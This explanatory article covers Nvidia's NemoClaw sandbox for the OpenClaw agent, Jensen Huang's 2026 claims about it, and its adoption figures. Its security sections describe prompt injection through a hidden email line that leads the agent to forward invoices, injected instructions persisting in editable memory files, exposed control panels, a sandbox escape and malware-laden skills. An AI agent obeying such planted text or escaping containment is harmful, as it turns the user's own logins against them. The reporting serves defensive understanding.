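# Nvidia's NemoClaw and Jensen Huang's 2026 claims about OpenClaw and AGI

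## What is OpenClaw, and why did Nvidia build software around it?

NemoClaw is free, open-source software from the chipmaker Nvidia that runs AI agents inside a restricted environment, limiting them to approved files, programs and websites. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions to reach a goal, using tools to do things such as run code or send messages. Nvidia released NemoClaw on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose, California. It built the software first for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Nvidia neither created nor owns. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a hobby, and in about four months it had become one of the most watched projects in programming.

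In the eight days starting with the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also called OpenClaw "definitely the next ChatGPT" on CNBC and told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with several competing definitions.

### How OpenClaw differs from a chatbot

The language model inside a chatbot only produces text. To act, it needs software that turns some of that text into actions. For example, the model writes a request to open a file, the software opens the file and returns its contents, and the model writes its next request. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer. Engineers call this software a harness. It gives the model tools and memory, and it runs the loop. OpenClaw is a harness with no model of its own, so the user connects one, either hosted by a company such as OpenAI or running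 on the user's own hardware. The harness and model together make an agent, which people informally call OpenClaw as well.

OpenClaw is what freeCodeCamp calls a local gateway process, a program that runs continuously in the background on the user's own computer or a rented server, collects messages from chat apps and passes each one to the model. The System Design Newsletter treats this as the basic difference from an assistant in a browser tab, which stops when the user closes the tab. People give OpenClaw instructions through apps they already have, and by November 2026 it listed 29 such channels, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and iMessage.

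OpenClaw stores its memory in plain text files on the machine where it runs, so a preference mentioned in one conversation carries over to the next. Users can add abilities by installing skills, which are folders containing written instructions for a task and often code to run. They can write their own skills or download other people's from ClawHub, the project's marketplace.

OpenClaw can also start work without being prompted. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* series contrasts ordinary agents, which run when prompted and then stop, with what it calls a "claw", an agent that is always on. At regular intervals, known as a heartbeat, a claw checks its task list and either acts on anything that needs doing or waits for the next check.

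All this uses a lot of model time. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers generally charge by the token. A simple chat reply takes one call to the model, while an agent makes a call for every step of a job and often rereads much of the accumulated text each time.

### One request, from message to finished action

Suppose a user sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking it to clear their inbox. The stages below follow the components described by the hosting company GoDaddy and by ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview*, an unofficial guide. The right-hand column lists the access each stage needs.

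| Stage | What happens | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message | The gateway picks up the WhatsApp message | A linked WhatsApp account, able to read and send |
| 2. Prompt | The gateway gathers the agent's standing instructions, its memory and its installed skills, and sends them to the model with the request | The agent's own files, and a key to the user's account with a model provider |
| 3. First action | The model asks for a list of unread mail, and the harness fetches it | A stored login for the mailbox |
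| 4. Reading | The text of the emails goes to the model, which sorts them | The same login; with a hosted model, the text leaves the machine |
| 5. Acting | The harness archives newsletters, deletes junk and sends short replies | The right to change, delete and send mail |
| 6. Loose ends | The harness opens an unsubscribe page or saves an attached invoice | Control of a browser, and write access to the disk |
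| 7. Finish | The harness notes a preference for next time and reports back on WhatsApp | Write access to memory, and WhatsApp again |

If the user adds "and do this every morning", a scheduled run repeats stages 2 to 7 with nobody at the keyboard.

Each of these permissions is ordinary for the task, but together they cover almost everything the user can do on the machine. *Beyond the Hype*, by the security-ratings firm SecurityScorecard, lists what an intruder gets by taking over a running agent: stored passwords and access keys, files on the disk, logged-in browser sessions, the ability to write to the victim's contacts as the victim, and whatever the agent has saved about the victim's life.

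An attacker may not need to break in, because at stage 4 the model reads text that strangers wrote. One of the emails could contain a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that tells the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the email as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell which part it should obey. If it follows the planted line, the harness forwards the invoices from the user's own account. Planting text that an agent mistakes for instructions is called prompt injection, and it works without any bug in the software.

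Users can write rules against this sort of thing, but some kinds are more reliable than others. OpenClaw keeps the agent's character and boundaries in a text file that it loads into every session. According to ClawDocs, the model usually follows a line there such as "never make purchases without approval", but only OpenClaw's separate approval settings and tool policies enforce anything. The agent can also edit its own files, which makes them a target because an injected instruction that reaches them could still be there the next day. The enforced approvals do offer protection, but they also cause interruptions, so someone who wants their inbox cleared by morning has an obvious reason to loosen them.

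### From side project to foundation

Steinberger introduced the program in November 2025, according to Reuters (2026). He has called it a weekend project that began as "WhatsApp Relay". It first became known as Clawdbot, a lobster-themed pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

The renaming came in the same week as the rush of users. In January the project passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and drew two million visitors in one week. By March it had more than 250,000 stars and had overtaken React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, as the most-starred software project there. A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure attention better than use. Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on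 27 January and filled with bots posting to one another. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle was "mostly performative", but also a live demonstration of what security researchers had been warning about.

Early on, Steinberger wrote, "Most non-techies should not install this." He added that the program was unfinished and that he knew about its sharp edges.

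On 15 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company. Altman said that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). On his blog, steipete, Steinberger wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but that this did not excite him because he had already spent 13 years building a company. He next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he said would need much more thought about safety.

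The foundation took a while to set up, and the only start date available, 8 July 2026, comes from the jobs board Simplify. The foundation is a US non-profit that employs the core team, signs each release and keeps the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Its donors include the University of Michigan, OpenAI, Amazon and Red Hat, and its stated rule is that donors do not own or direct the project. Nvidia is one of its partners.

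OpenClaw's independence depends partly on Peter Steinberger. When OpenClaw announced the foundation, it said that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Steinberger works at OpenAI, where he leads Claw Labs, a team that contributes improvements to the project. OpenAI has no formal control over OpenClaw, but it employs the person who has the final say on the code. Nvidia has no formal control either, and it does not employ Steinberger. When Nvidia released NemoClaw in March, the foundation was still a plan and the project had not yet hired any full-time staff.

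### Control panels open to the internet

OpenClaw's security problems began before the project had settled on its name. According to MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, on 25 January a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could open. Through them, the researcher could read the login details for connected applications. The researcher also used the chat window to get the agent to run its skills, and gained full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated software environment in which the agent was running.

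Several security firms then scanned the whole internet for such panels:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives a count of 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.
- At the security firm Bitsight, Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 separate installations that were online at some point between 27 January and 8 February.
- SecurityScorecard published a figure of 40,214 on 9 February.

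These numbers do not form a growth curve, because each firm counted differently. Censys searched for the control page's title on one day, Bitsight added up daily scans of OpenClaw's usual network port, and SecurityScorecard matched the page's small icon. The highest number, 40,214 instances, requires the most caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* put those instances on 28,663 distinct internet addresses, and SecurityScorecard found an active control panel on 23,505 of them.

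Censys noted that most of the reachable installations it found still required an access key before they would do anything. But Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a password. Versions from before the final name change could run with no password.

The firms also disagreed about whose fault this was. SecurityScorecard blamed the software, which it said accepted connections from the whole internet "out of the box". Censys, however, found that by default OpenClaw accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a community code review, suggests an explanation for the difference. It reports that a normal installation was closed to the network by default, while the ready-made configuration for Docker, a popular tool for packaging programs, was open. The review is partisan, since it was written to rebut outside criticism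 of OpenClaw, but its explanation fits what both firms saw. It also fits Cruz's account that people got into trouble when they tried to make their assistant reachable from anywhere, ran into a security error, and changed settings until the error went away.

Outdated versions added to the risk. On 29 January the project fixed a flaw that let an attacker take full control of an agent once its user clicked a malicious link, even if the machine could not be reached from the internet. The same release closed a way to escape the Docker sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Of the control panels SecurityScorecard found, 78% still carried one of the project's two earlier names, so they predated both fixes.

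Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat intelligence, said in the company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that counts of exposed installations normally start high and fall as people apply patches, but that OpenClaw's kept climbing as new users arrived. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes a later sharp drop, from a February peak to 63,070 live installations on 31 March, two weeks after NemoClaw came out. That was still well above the early February counts.

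### Malware in the skill marketplace

Even if a user kept the control panel closed, installing a malicious skill could let an attacker in. ClawHub did little to screen who published skills. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

The most thorough early audit came from the security firm Koi at the start of February. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to go through every skill on ClawHub, then checked the findings himself. Koi (2026) judged 341 of the 2,857 skills malicious, or about 12%. It traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

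The main trick was to disguise malware as software that a skill needed. The skill had a plausible name, such as one suggesting a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, and professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install another program first. On Windows, that program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. It came in a password-protected archive to keep virus scanners from inspecting it. On a Mac, the program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and that collects saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of crypto wallet.

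A few skills didn't need the extra download. Two prediction-market tools worked as advertised, but a line of code hidden in the search function gave the attacker a live connection to the machine. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's file of secret keys to an outside address.

By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824, but the malicious share had fallen to just under 8% because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Headlines about a doubling left out the falling share. Bitdefender put the share at about 17% of the skills it had analysed, a figure that Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites next to Koi's. VPNCentral, apparently using data from the security company Antiy, gives 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, 677 of them from one account. That is hard to reconcile with Koi's lower count eleven days later, unless Antiy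 included packages that ClawHub had already removed. All these firms sell protection against such threats, and Koi launched a skill scanner in the same post, but it also named every skill in its original 341, so anyone could check them. Around a tenth of the skills on ClawHub in early February seems a fair estimate of the malicious share.

### Why Nvidia stepped in

By late February, OpenClaw had a huge following and a security record that would worry any company's IT department. Bitsight had already traced exposed installations to organisations in healthcare, finance and government. Patches could fix particular bugs, but they could do little about a user who installs a malicious skill or an email containing instructions that lead the model to misuse a login it legitimately holds, because in both cases OpenClaw is working as designed.

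Nvidia's post cites researchers' worries about how such tools handle sensitive data and logins as its reason for acting. Nvidia says it is contributing code and security advice directly to OpenClaw, and it presents NemoClaw as a way to make always-on agents safer for enterprises. NemoClaw leaves OpenClaw mostly unchanged and limits it from the outside by running it in a sandbox called OpenShell. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support always-on agents, because it sells the chips that run them. In the same post, it estimates that these agents need 1,000 times as much computation as the reasoning models before them.

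On 11 March, five days before NemoClaw appeared, Ars Technica's *Nvidia is reportedly planning its own open source OpenClaw competitor* (2026) relayed a Wired report that Nvidia had been pitching the software to companies including Salesforce, Cisco, Google, Adobe and CrowdStrike. The word "competitor" was slightly misleading, because NemoClaw uses a single command to install OpenClaw itself, along with a sandbox around it and Nvidia's open Nemotron models.

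### The eight days in March 2026

- Monday 16 March: Huang gives the opening keynote at GTC and announces NemoClaw, as GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community* reports. Nvidia releases the code the same day, which SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026) confirms. Huang calls OpenClaw "the operating system for personal AI", a line that Quartz's *Nvidia wants in on the OpenClaw craze* (2026) picked up.
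- Tuesday 17 March: In an interview with CNBC, Huang calls OpenClaw "definitely the next ChatGPT".
- Monday 23 March: Lex Fridman publishes his conversation with Huang, which contains the remark about AGI. Some outlets date the episode to 22 March.

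## What did Huang mean by "the next ChatGPT", and has OpenClaw become that?

Over two days in March, Huang compared OpenClaw with Windows, the Mac, Linux, HTML, Kubernetes and ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT comparison made the headlines. Nearly nine months later, OpenClaw has a far smaller audience than ChatGPT, and most of the public excitement has gone. But it did change what the big AI companies build, so how well the claim has held up depends a good deal on what he meant.

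### What he said, and where

In his keynote on 16 March, Huang said that OpenClaw manages files and tools, schedules jobs, starts helper agents, and sends and receives messages. He pointed out that one would describe an operating system the same way. According to NVIDIA's (2026) transcript, he said OpenClaw had open-sourced "essentially the operating system of agentic computers" and likened it to Windows, which made personal computers possible. The comparison to the Mac comes from a written statement carried by GamesBeat, alongside the line about an operating system for personal AI.

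He also called OpenClaw as big a deal as HTML, the language of web pages, and Linux, the free operating system on most of the world's servers. Every company had once needed a strategy for those two, he said, and for Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of servers. Now every company needed an OpenClaw strategy. (The transcript reads "open strategy", evidently a mishearing by the software that produced it. Dastin (2026), in *Jensen Huang wants every company to have an OpenClaw plan*, got it right for Reuters.)

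Huang made the ChatGPT comparison the following day, prompted by Jim Cramer, the host of CNBC's *Mad Money*. In the transcript from CNBC (2026), Cramer recalls Huang telling him early on that ChatGPT would be big, and suggests that OpenClaw "could be the next thing". Huang replies, "This is definitely the next ChatGPT." A few minutes later, when Cramer asks why Nvidia's shares are stuck at $183, Huang brings the subject up himself, saying, "OpenClaw is as big of a deal as ChatGPT, no doubt." On another CNBC programme that morning, Cramer had said that Huang told him in conversation the day before that NemoClaw might be even bigger than ChatGPT. Huang neither confirmed nor corrected this, and talked about chip orders instead.

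Huang did not use the "next ChatGPT" line when he discussed OpenClaw in the keynote, though some sites place it there. The mix-up may come from Nvidia's label for that part of the video, "The ChatGPT Moment for Long-Running, Autonomous Agents". About twenty minutes later, he announced that the ChatGPT moment of self-driving cars had arrived too. He makes this comparison readily, which is a reason to discount it a little.

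### Why he thought so

Huang never set out the full argument in one place, but most of it appears in his talks that spring. In a public conversation in May, transcribed in Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, he explains that ChatGPT mattered because it could generate. By his account, agents grew directly out of this ability, because a model that can generate text can also generate intermediate thoughts, which allow it to reason, and commands for other programs, which allow it to use tools.

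Agents are also worth more money. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said nobody paid for web search because information alone rarely seems worth paying for. But companies do pay for work. Nvidia pays its programmers several hundred thousand dollars a year, and he said they all now use coding agents.

But programming may be a special case. A program either runs or fails, so an agent can check its own work and try again without help. When the interviewer raised this, Huang gave the example of designing a kitchen, which he repeated to Cramer the next day. In his example, the user supplies one photo of their current kitchen and another of a kitchen they would love to have. The agent reads manuals, learns to use 3-D design tools, picks furniture and produces a design. It then compares the design with the second photo, decides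 that its own version isn't as good, and starts again. A kitchen design has no pass-or-fail test, so the agent uses the photo instead. Huang even thinks AI does better as a task becomes more subjective.

That is persuasive about how a kitchen looks, but less so about whether it works. Comparing a drawing with a photo will not reveal that the oven door hits the island, or that the sink is nowhere near a drain. The interviewer thought AI does well on tasks with a right answer, such as coding, and on tasks without one, such as making pictures, but was similarly unsure how well it would handle the work in between.

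OpenAI had sold developers access to GPT-3 since 2020, but few other people noticed until ChatGPT put a simple chat window on a later version of the model. Huang sees OpenClaw doing the same for agents, since anybody can get their own by typing one line into a console. He told CNBC that people ask a chatbot what, how and where, while they ask an agent to "build, create, help, organize".

The weak point in the comparison is the word "anybody". ChatGPT needed only a web browser, while OpenClaw in March needed a console, access to a model and some willingness to take risks. Steinberger himself had advised most non-technical people not to use it. Programmers already had agents. In the May conversation Huang credited Anthropic's Claude Code as the first agent to do really productive work, and he did not mention OpenClaw. If Claude Code brought agents to programmers, the case for OpenClaw as the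 next ChatGPT depends on its bringing them to everyone else.

### Three things the phrase could mean

Taken literally, the next ChatGPT would be a product with a comparable number of users, meaning hundreds of millions a week. On a looser reading, people would give jobs to an always-on agent as routinely as they now ask a chatbot questions, and OpenClaw would be a main reason. The loosest reading is about OpenClaw's effect on the industry, which would show in rival companies changing their plans and investors moving their money.

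Huang gave no number or date, so nobody can hold him to a forecast. "As big of a deal" sounds more like a claim about OpenClaw's effect on people's habits or the industry than about its number of users. But he repeatedly paired the remark with a claim about record popularity, which gives people a reason to count users.

### How many people use it?

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old, and 800 million in October 2025. Willison (2026) dates OpenClaw's first code to 25 November 2025, so it is now a year old as well. There is no comparable public count of its active users, partly because it runs on people's own machines, so estimates have to rely on indirect measures.

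One is downloads, for which Clawspiral's *State of OpenClaw 2026* (2026), from an anonymous website, gives a total of 12 million by late May. Even if every download came from a different person, that would be about an eighth of ChatGPT's weekly audience when it was a year old. Some people certainly downloaded OpenClaw more than once. 字母榜's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "The father of the lobster, trapped in the lobster", counts 106 stable releases in 230 days, so a user who installed every release might have downloaded it every two or three days.

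The same article reports that weekly downloads from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, peaked above 1.5 million in mid-March and had fallen back to their pre-boom level by the end of August. Part of that drop is probably due to existing users having nothing new to download, because the project had gone nearly seven weeks without a stable release. *Agents Unleashed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenClaw had millions of installations within days of taking off in late January. That is hard to reconcile with 1.5 million downloads in its best week, unless most people installed it some other way.

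GitHub stars are the most quoted measure and probably the least useful one for this purpose. People seldom remove a star, even after deleting the software, so the total rarely falls and its growth rate is more informative. The later counts below come from ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) and *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), both machine-written summaries of blog posts.

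| Date in 2026 | OpenClaw's stars | Average gain per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 196,000 | about 2,400, from the first code | Willison |
| 24 May | 374,000 | about 1,800 | Clawspiral |
| 8 September | about 389,000 | about 140 | ClawBeat |
| 2 October | over 390,000 | too close to the last count to tell | ClawBeat |

字母榜 describes an even steeper fall, from an average of 5,900 new stars a day in February and March to about 800 a week in late August. The August figure fits the table. The earlier figure fits the first half of February but can't be right for the whole two months, because at that pace OpenClaw would have passed 450,000 stars by April. On any of these figures, interest in OpenClaw has fallen by well over 90%. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* (Franzen, 2026) points to the same March peak in Google searches.

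Much of the attention has moved to Hermes Agent, a rival open-source harness from Nous Research. It had 243,000 stars in early September and was gaining nearly 9,000 a week. If both projects kept up their late-summer pace, Hermes would overtake OpenClaw in stars around January 2027.

Token traffic gives a better idea of whether people still use the software, and by that measure OpenClaw looks healthier. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which programs send requests to hundreds of models, and it publishes how many tokens each program uses. Three undated snapshots of its OpenClaw page exist, and their order can be inferred from the growing number of models listed. In the earliest, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* (2026), OpenClaw had used 6.95 trillion tokens and ranked second among all programs that day. The next shows 4.65 trillion and eighth place, and the latest, apparently from October or later,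 shows 13.6 trillion and ninth place. Because the total fell before it rose, it must cover a recent period, probably a month.

OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter thus roughly doubled even as its ranking slipped, because other programs grew faster. People clearly haven't all abandoned it, but the number of users may not have doubled, since a claw consumes tokens at every heartbeat whether or not anybody has asked it for anything. If the average user went through 10 million tokens a month, 13.6 trillion would mean about 1.4 million people. At 100 million each, it would mean 136,000. These figures leave out people who connect OpenClaw directly to a model company or run a model at home, so the true number is higher. A reasonable guess is a few million regular users at most, which would be far fewer than ChatGPT had at the same age.

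### The most popular open-source project in history?

Huang told both the keynote audience and CNBC that OpenClaw was the most popular open-source project in the history of humanity, and that in weeks it had exceeded what Linux did in 30 years. OpenClaw has far more stars than Linux's page on GitHub, which gives his claim some support. In August, the GitHub blog post *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) still called it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. OpenClaw has the most stars of any software project, but a few collections of links and teaching materials have more.

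The comparison with Linux is unfair because Linux dates from 1991 and GitHub from 2008, so nobody could star Linux there for its first 17 years. Its GitHub page is also only a copy, and its developers do most of their work elsewhere, by email.

The claim is wrong if measured by use. Linux runs every Android phone, all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers and most web servers, as well as the machines that host many OpenClaw agents.

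The Linux comparison has held up better on corporate support. Linux became dependable partly because companies that relied on it paid people to maintain it, and something similar has started to happen with OpenClaw. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described a project still run by volunteers and unable to decide whether to remain an experiment or become something companies could rely on. In September, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation* (Watt, 2026) announced the backing of Red Hat, a company that built its business on Linux.

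### Has it changed how people use computers?

The best evidence that OpenClaw reached beyond programmers comes from China. *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (Vanian, 2026) includes a photograph of people queuing at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing on 11 March to have it installed on their laptops. A video in Huang's keynote mentioned hundreds more queuing in Shenzhen. Chinese users call running an agent "raising a lobster". But OpenClaw was still far from being the next ChatGPT, because these people needed help installing it, while ChatGPT users only had to open a web page.

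字母榜 calls the old set-up absurdly difficult and says that version 2.0, released on 31 August, let people get started without much technical knowledge. By then, it says, the lobster craze was long over.

Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners was then the only one of about 70 Nvidia analysts recommending that investors sell the shares. He told Vanian that he had always doubted AI had any real consumer use, but understood the excitement after trying OpenClaw on a Mac Mini. As a father of three, he gets about ten emails a week that he dreads reading, and he would love an agent to tell him which ones matter. But he also found the software "janky" and "incredibly insecure", said that his Mac Mini was only half working, and kept his sell rating.

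Companies have been more cautious still. When OpenClaw announced a version for businesses in September, Lin (2026) admitted in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that deployment of always-on agents "remains limited" and that most organisations' IT departments ban such software by default. Lin was promoting a product as the remedy, but projects seldom admit that most companies ban their software. The chief architect was still "wooing the enterprise" in late November, according to the headline of ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

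The habit may yet spread through other companies' products. Drew reported in *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw* that Anthropic's Claude agents had acquired many of the features that made OpenClaw famous, including the ability to control a person's computer and take orders through messaging apps. According to ClawBeat's October summary, OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent have also built similar background agents into their consumer products. ClawBeat argues that this removed most people's reason to install OpenClaw. OpenClaw seems to have shown many people that they wanted an agent and then lost many of them to competitors, whereas ChatGPT kept its users even though it also had imitators within months.

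### Did it shake the industry?

The comparison with ChatGPT holds up best in OpenClaw's effect on large companies. Within about three weeks of OpenClaw's sudden rise, OpenAI had hired its creator. A month later, Nvidia featured it prominently in its biggest speech of the year, and by that week Anthropic was adding similar features. OpenClaw has had a smaller effect than ChatGPT, which set off a spending race that continues four years later, but few hobby projects have changed the plans of so many large companies so quickly.

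On 18 March, the day after Huang's CNBC interview, shares in the Chinese AI company MiniMax rose more than 22% in Hong Kong, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), and those of its rival Zhipu rose about 14%. Both companies sell agent tools built on OpenClaw. Shares in UCloud, a Shanghai cloud computing firm, rose 13%. Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Touts OpenClaw As 'Definitely' The Next ChatGPT* says instead that MiniMax and Zhipu both rose more than 19%, perhaps because it used prices from a different time of day.

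Some of the rise in the Chinese shares was probably due to general enthusiasm about AI rather than to OpenClaw. The memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung also rose that day, by nearly 9% and over 7%, after Huang projected $1 trillion in orders for Nvidia's chips.

### Are the models becoming interchangeable?

Vanian concluded in an article for CNBC that OpenClaw could turn models into a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price. OpenClaw works with almost any model, so users can switch whenever a cheaper one is good enough. If they do, the profit would go to whoever makes the software around the models, which would be bad news for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined private valuation was then more than $1 trillion. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology said, "The models become the engine; the agent framework becomes the car." David Hendrickson, a consultant,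 said developers were already moving to Chinese models because they were good enough and cheaper to run.

The later OpenRouter data support Hendrickson. Nine of the ten models most used with OpenClaw were Chinese, and they accounted for more than four-fifths of the tokens. A preview model from the Chinese company StepFun made up almost half. The tenth was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with about 2%. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was in the top ten.

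But OpenRouter attracts people who shop around for models. Someone who wants Claude or GPT can connect OpenClaw to an existing subscription, and those tokens don't pass through OpenRouter. The figures show that many users will run an agent on a cheap model, but not what share of all OpenClaw users do, or whether anyone trusts a cheap model with difficult work.

Jerry Chen of the venture capital firm Greylock disagrees. He told CNBC that OpenClaw attracted attention because it made AI tangible to people outside the field, and that the leading models behind agents are as important as ever and remain more powerful than open models. Greylock has invested in Anthropic, so Chen has a financial interest in this view. He also asked whether OpenClaw would become the standard, as Linux did, or just "the first of many" such systems.

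So far OpenClaw looks like the first of many, which counts against Bader's version of the argument. Gavriel Cohen, an Israeli developer, worried that OpenClaw would mix up his WhatsApp groups and tell a colleague about his daughter's ballet class. With Claude Code's help, he wrote his own alternative, NanoClaw, in a matter of days and then founded a company around it. If one person can replace OpenClaw that quickly, it is a commodity too. Huang's remarks at Milken in May also count against the argument. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were now making excellent margins on their tokens and racing to find more computing capacity. He has an interest in saying so, since Nvidia supplies both companies and has invested in them, but sellers of a commodity don't usually earn such margins. Cheap models have taken over a lot of routine agent work, but customers still pay well for the best ones.

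### The October endorsement for robotics

Huang still backs OpenClaw. In *Nvidia backs OpenClaw, putting robotics potential, agent security in focus*, Liang (2026) reported for the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES on 19 October that Huang had endorsed it as a foundation for future technology, particularly robotics. This goes beyond what he told Cramer in March, when he distinguished physical agents, meaning robots, from digital ones and discussed OpenClaw only as a digital agent.

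In principle, it is a short step from software to robots, because a harness passes a model's requests to tools, and a robot's arm can be a tool just as a browser can. But a harness would suit planning better than movement. A robot can wait a few seconds for a model to select which shelf to visit, but it needs much faster control software to keep its balance.

Huang also raised the problem of behavioural drift, in which an agent gradually departs from what its owner intended. He described how Nvidia is trying to contain agents with sandboxes, permissions, monitoring and hardware controls. A drifting agent might delete the wrong emails on a laptop, or could injure somebody if it controls a robot.

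## What happens when an agent runs inside NemoClaw?

NemoClaw is a set of tools that installs an existing harness, such as OpenClaw, inside Nvidia's OpenShell sandbox, connects it to a language model and helps the operator manage it. Nvidia calls NemoClaw an "open-source reference stack", meaning a working example of how to combine several programs, which people can run as is or adapt.

News reports have called NemoClaw a development kit and a platform, and Nvidia's own descriptions have varied too. Nvidia's *Overview*, an early piece of documentation, described it as "the OpenClaw plugin for NVIDIA OpenShell". In June, Nvidia's *NemoClaw* (2026) promoted it as an "enterprise-grade distribution of OpenClaw", and its product page now calls it "a collection of open blueprints". The descriptions changed partly because the product did. NemoClaw ran only OpenClaw at first, but it now also supports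 Hermes and LangChain Deep Agents Code, a coding agent that works in a terminal. "Distribution" is fair insofar as NemoClaw installs a fixed version of OpenClaw with settings Nvidia chose. "Enterprise-grade" is harder to defend, because Nvidia's technical documentation still describes an early preview for one trusted operator on one machine.

The model requests actions and the harness carries them out, but OpenShell encloses the harness and controls which actions are allowed. NemoClaw chooses what goes into the sandbox, writes the rules that OpenShell enforces and gives the operator commands for starting, inspecting and rebuilding everything. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Details*, OpenShell can contain almost any program. A developer could therefore use it without NemoClaw, but would have to make those choices alone.

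NemoClaw itself runs on the host, which is the operator's own computer or server. The harness runs inside the sandbox. Between the sandbox and the outside world is the OpenShell gateway, which holds the real passwords and keys and passes on approved traffic. (OpenClaw's own gateway, the program that collects chat messages, is separate and runs inside the sandbox.)

Most of the detail on how these parts work comes from Nvidia's documentation, which describes how the software is supposed to behave. The documentation goes out of date quickly, because NemoClaw had reached version 0.0.145 by the latest notes and several features from the spring have since changed or been removed.

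### Installation, step by step

The operator needs a computer with Docker or similar container software, at least four processor cores, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk space, according to the project's GitHub front page (NVIDIA, 2026). A single command then downloads the installer and starts a series of questions. NemoClaw creates a new copy of OpenClaw in the sandbox rather than moving an existing one, so anything the operator's old agent had learned stays behind unless the operator copies it across.

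The current sequence, as set out in NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview*, goes roughly like this:

1. NemoClaw checks whether the computer is suitable, and stops if it finds a serious problem. The operator can also run this check alone beforehand. It changes nothing on the machine, and its verdict is "supported", "incompatible" or "inconclusive".
2. It finds the right blueprint, confirms that the blueprint works with the installed version of OpenShell, and verifies the blueprint's digest.
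3. It tests the model provider that the operator has picked, along with the key for the account.
4. It works out what it has to create or update, such as the gateway, the connection to the model, the access rules and the sandbox.
5. It tells OpenShell to make those changes, and the harness starts inside the new sandbox.

The blueprint in step 2 is a package of settings with a version number. It specifies the sandbox image (the software that the sandbox starts from), the harness, the network rules and how to reach a model. Two people who install from the same blueprint and give the same answers should get the same sandbox, which makes problems easier to reproduce.

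A digest is a short fingerprint that a mathematical function calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different digest. NemoClaw calculates the blueprint's digest and compares it with the expected value. If the two differ, somebody has altered the package or the download has damaged it, and NemoClaw stops before it touches the sandbox. A match proves only that this is the package Nvidia intended, not that its rules are well written.

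Nvidia applies the same caution to the sandbox image. Software publishers often attach the label "latest" to their newest image, so the software it refers to can change from week to week. According to NVIDIA's *NemoHermes CLI Commands Reference*, a normal installation looks for the image that matches its exact version, and if that image is missing or incompatible, it builds one locally instead of using "latest".

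The provider test in step 3 spares operators the common annoyance of learning after a long installation that their key was wrong. For some custom servers, NemoClaw sends the model a real request and waits for an answer. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Inference Options* (2026) lists four choices for an operator whose key fails: enter it again, pick another provider, retry or leave. NemoClaw also saves its progress, so an operator whose connection drops can usually resume. It repeats the safety checks on resuming because the machine may have changed.

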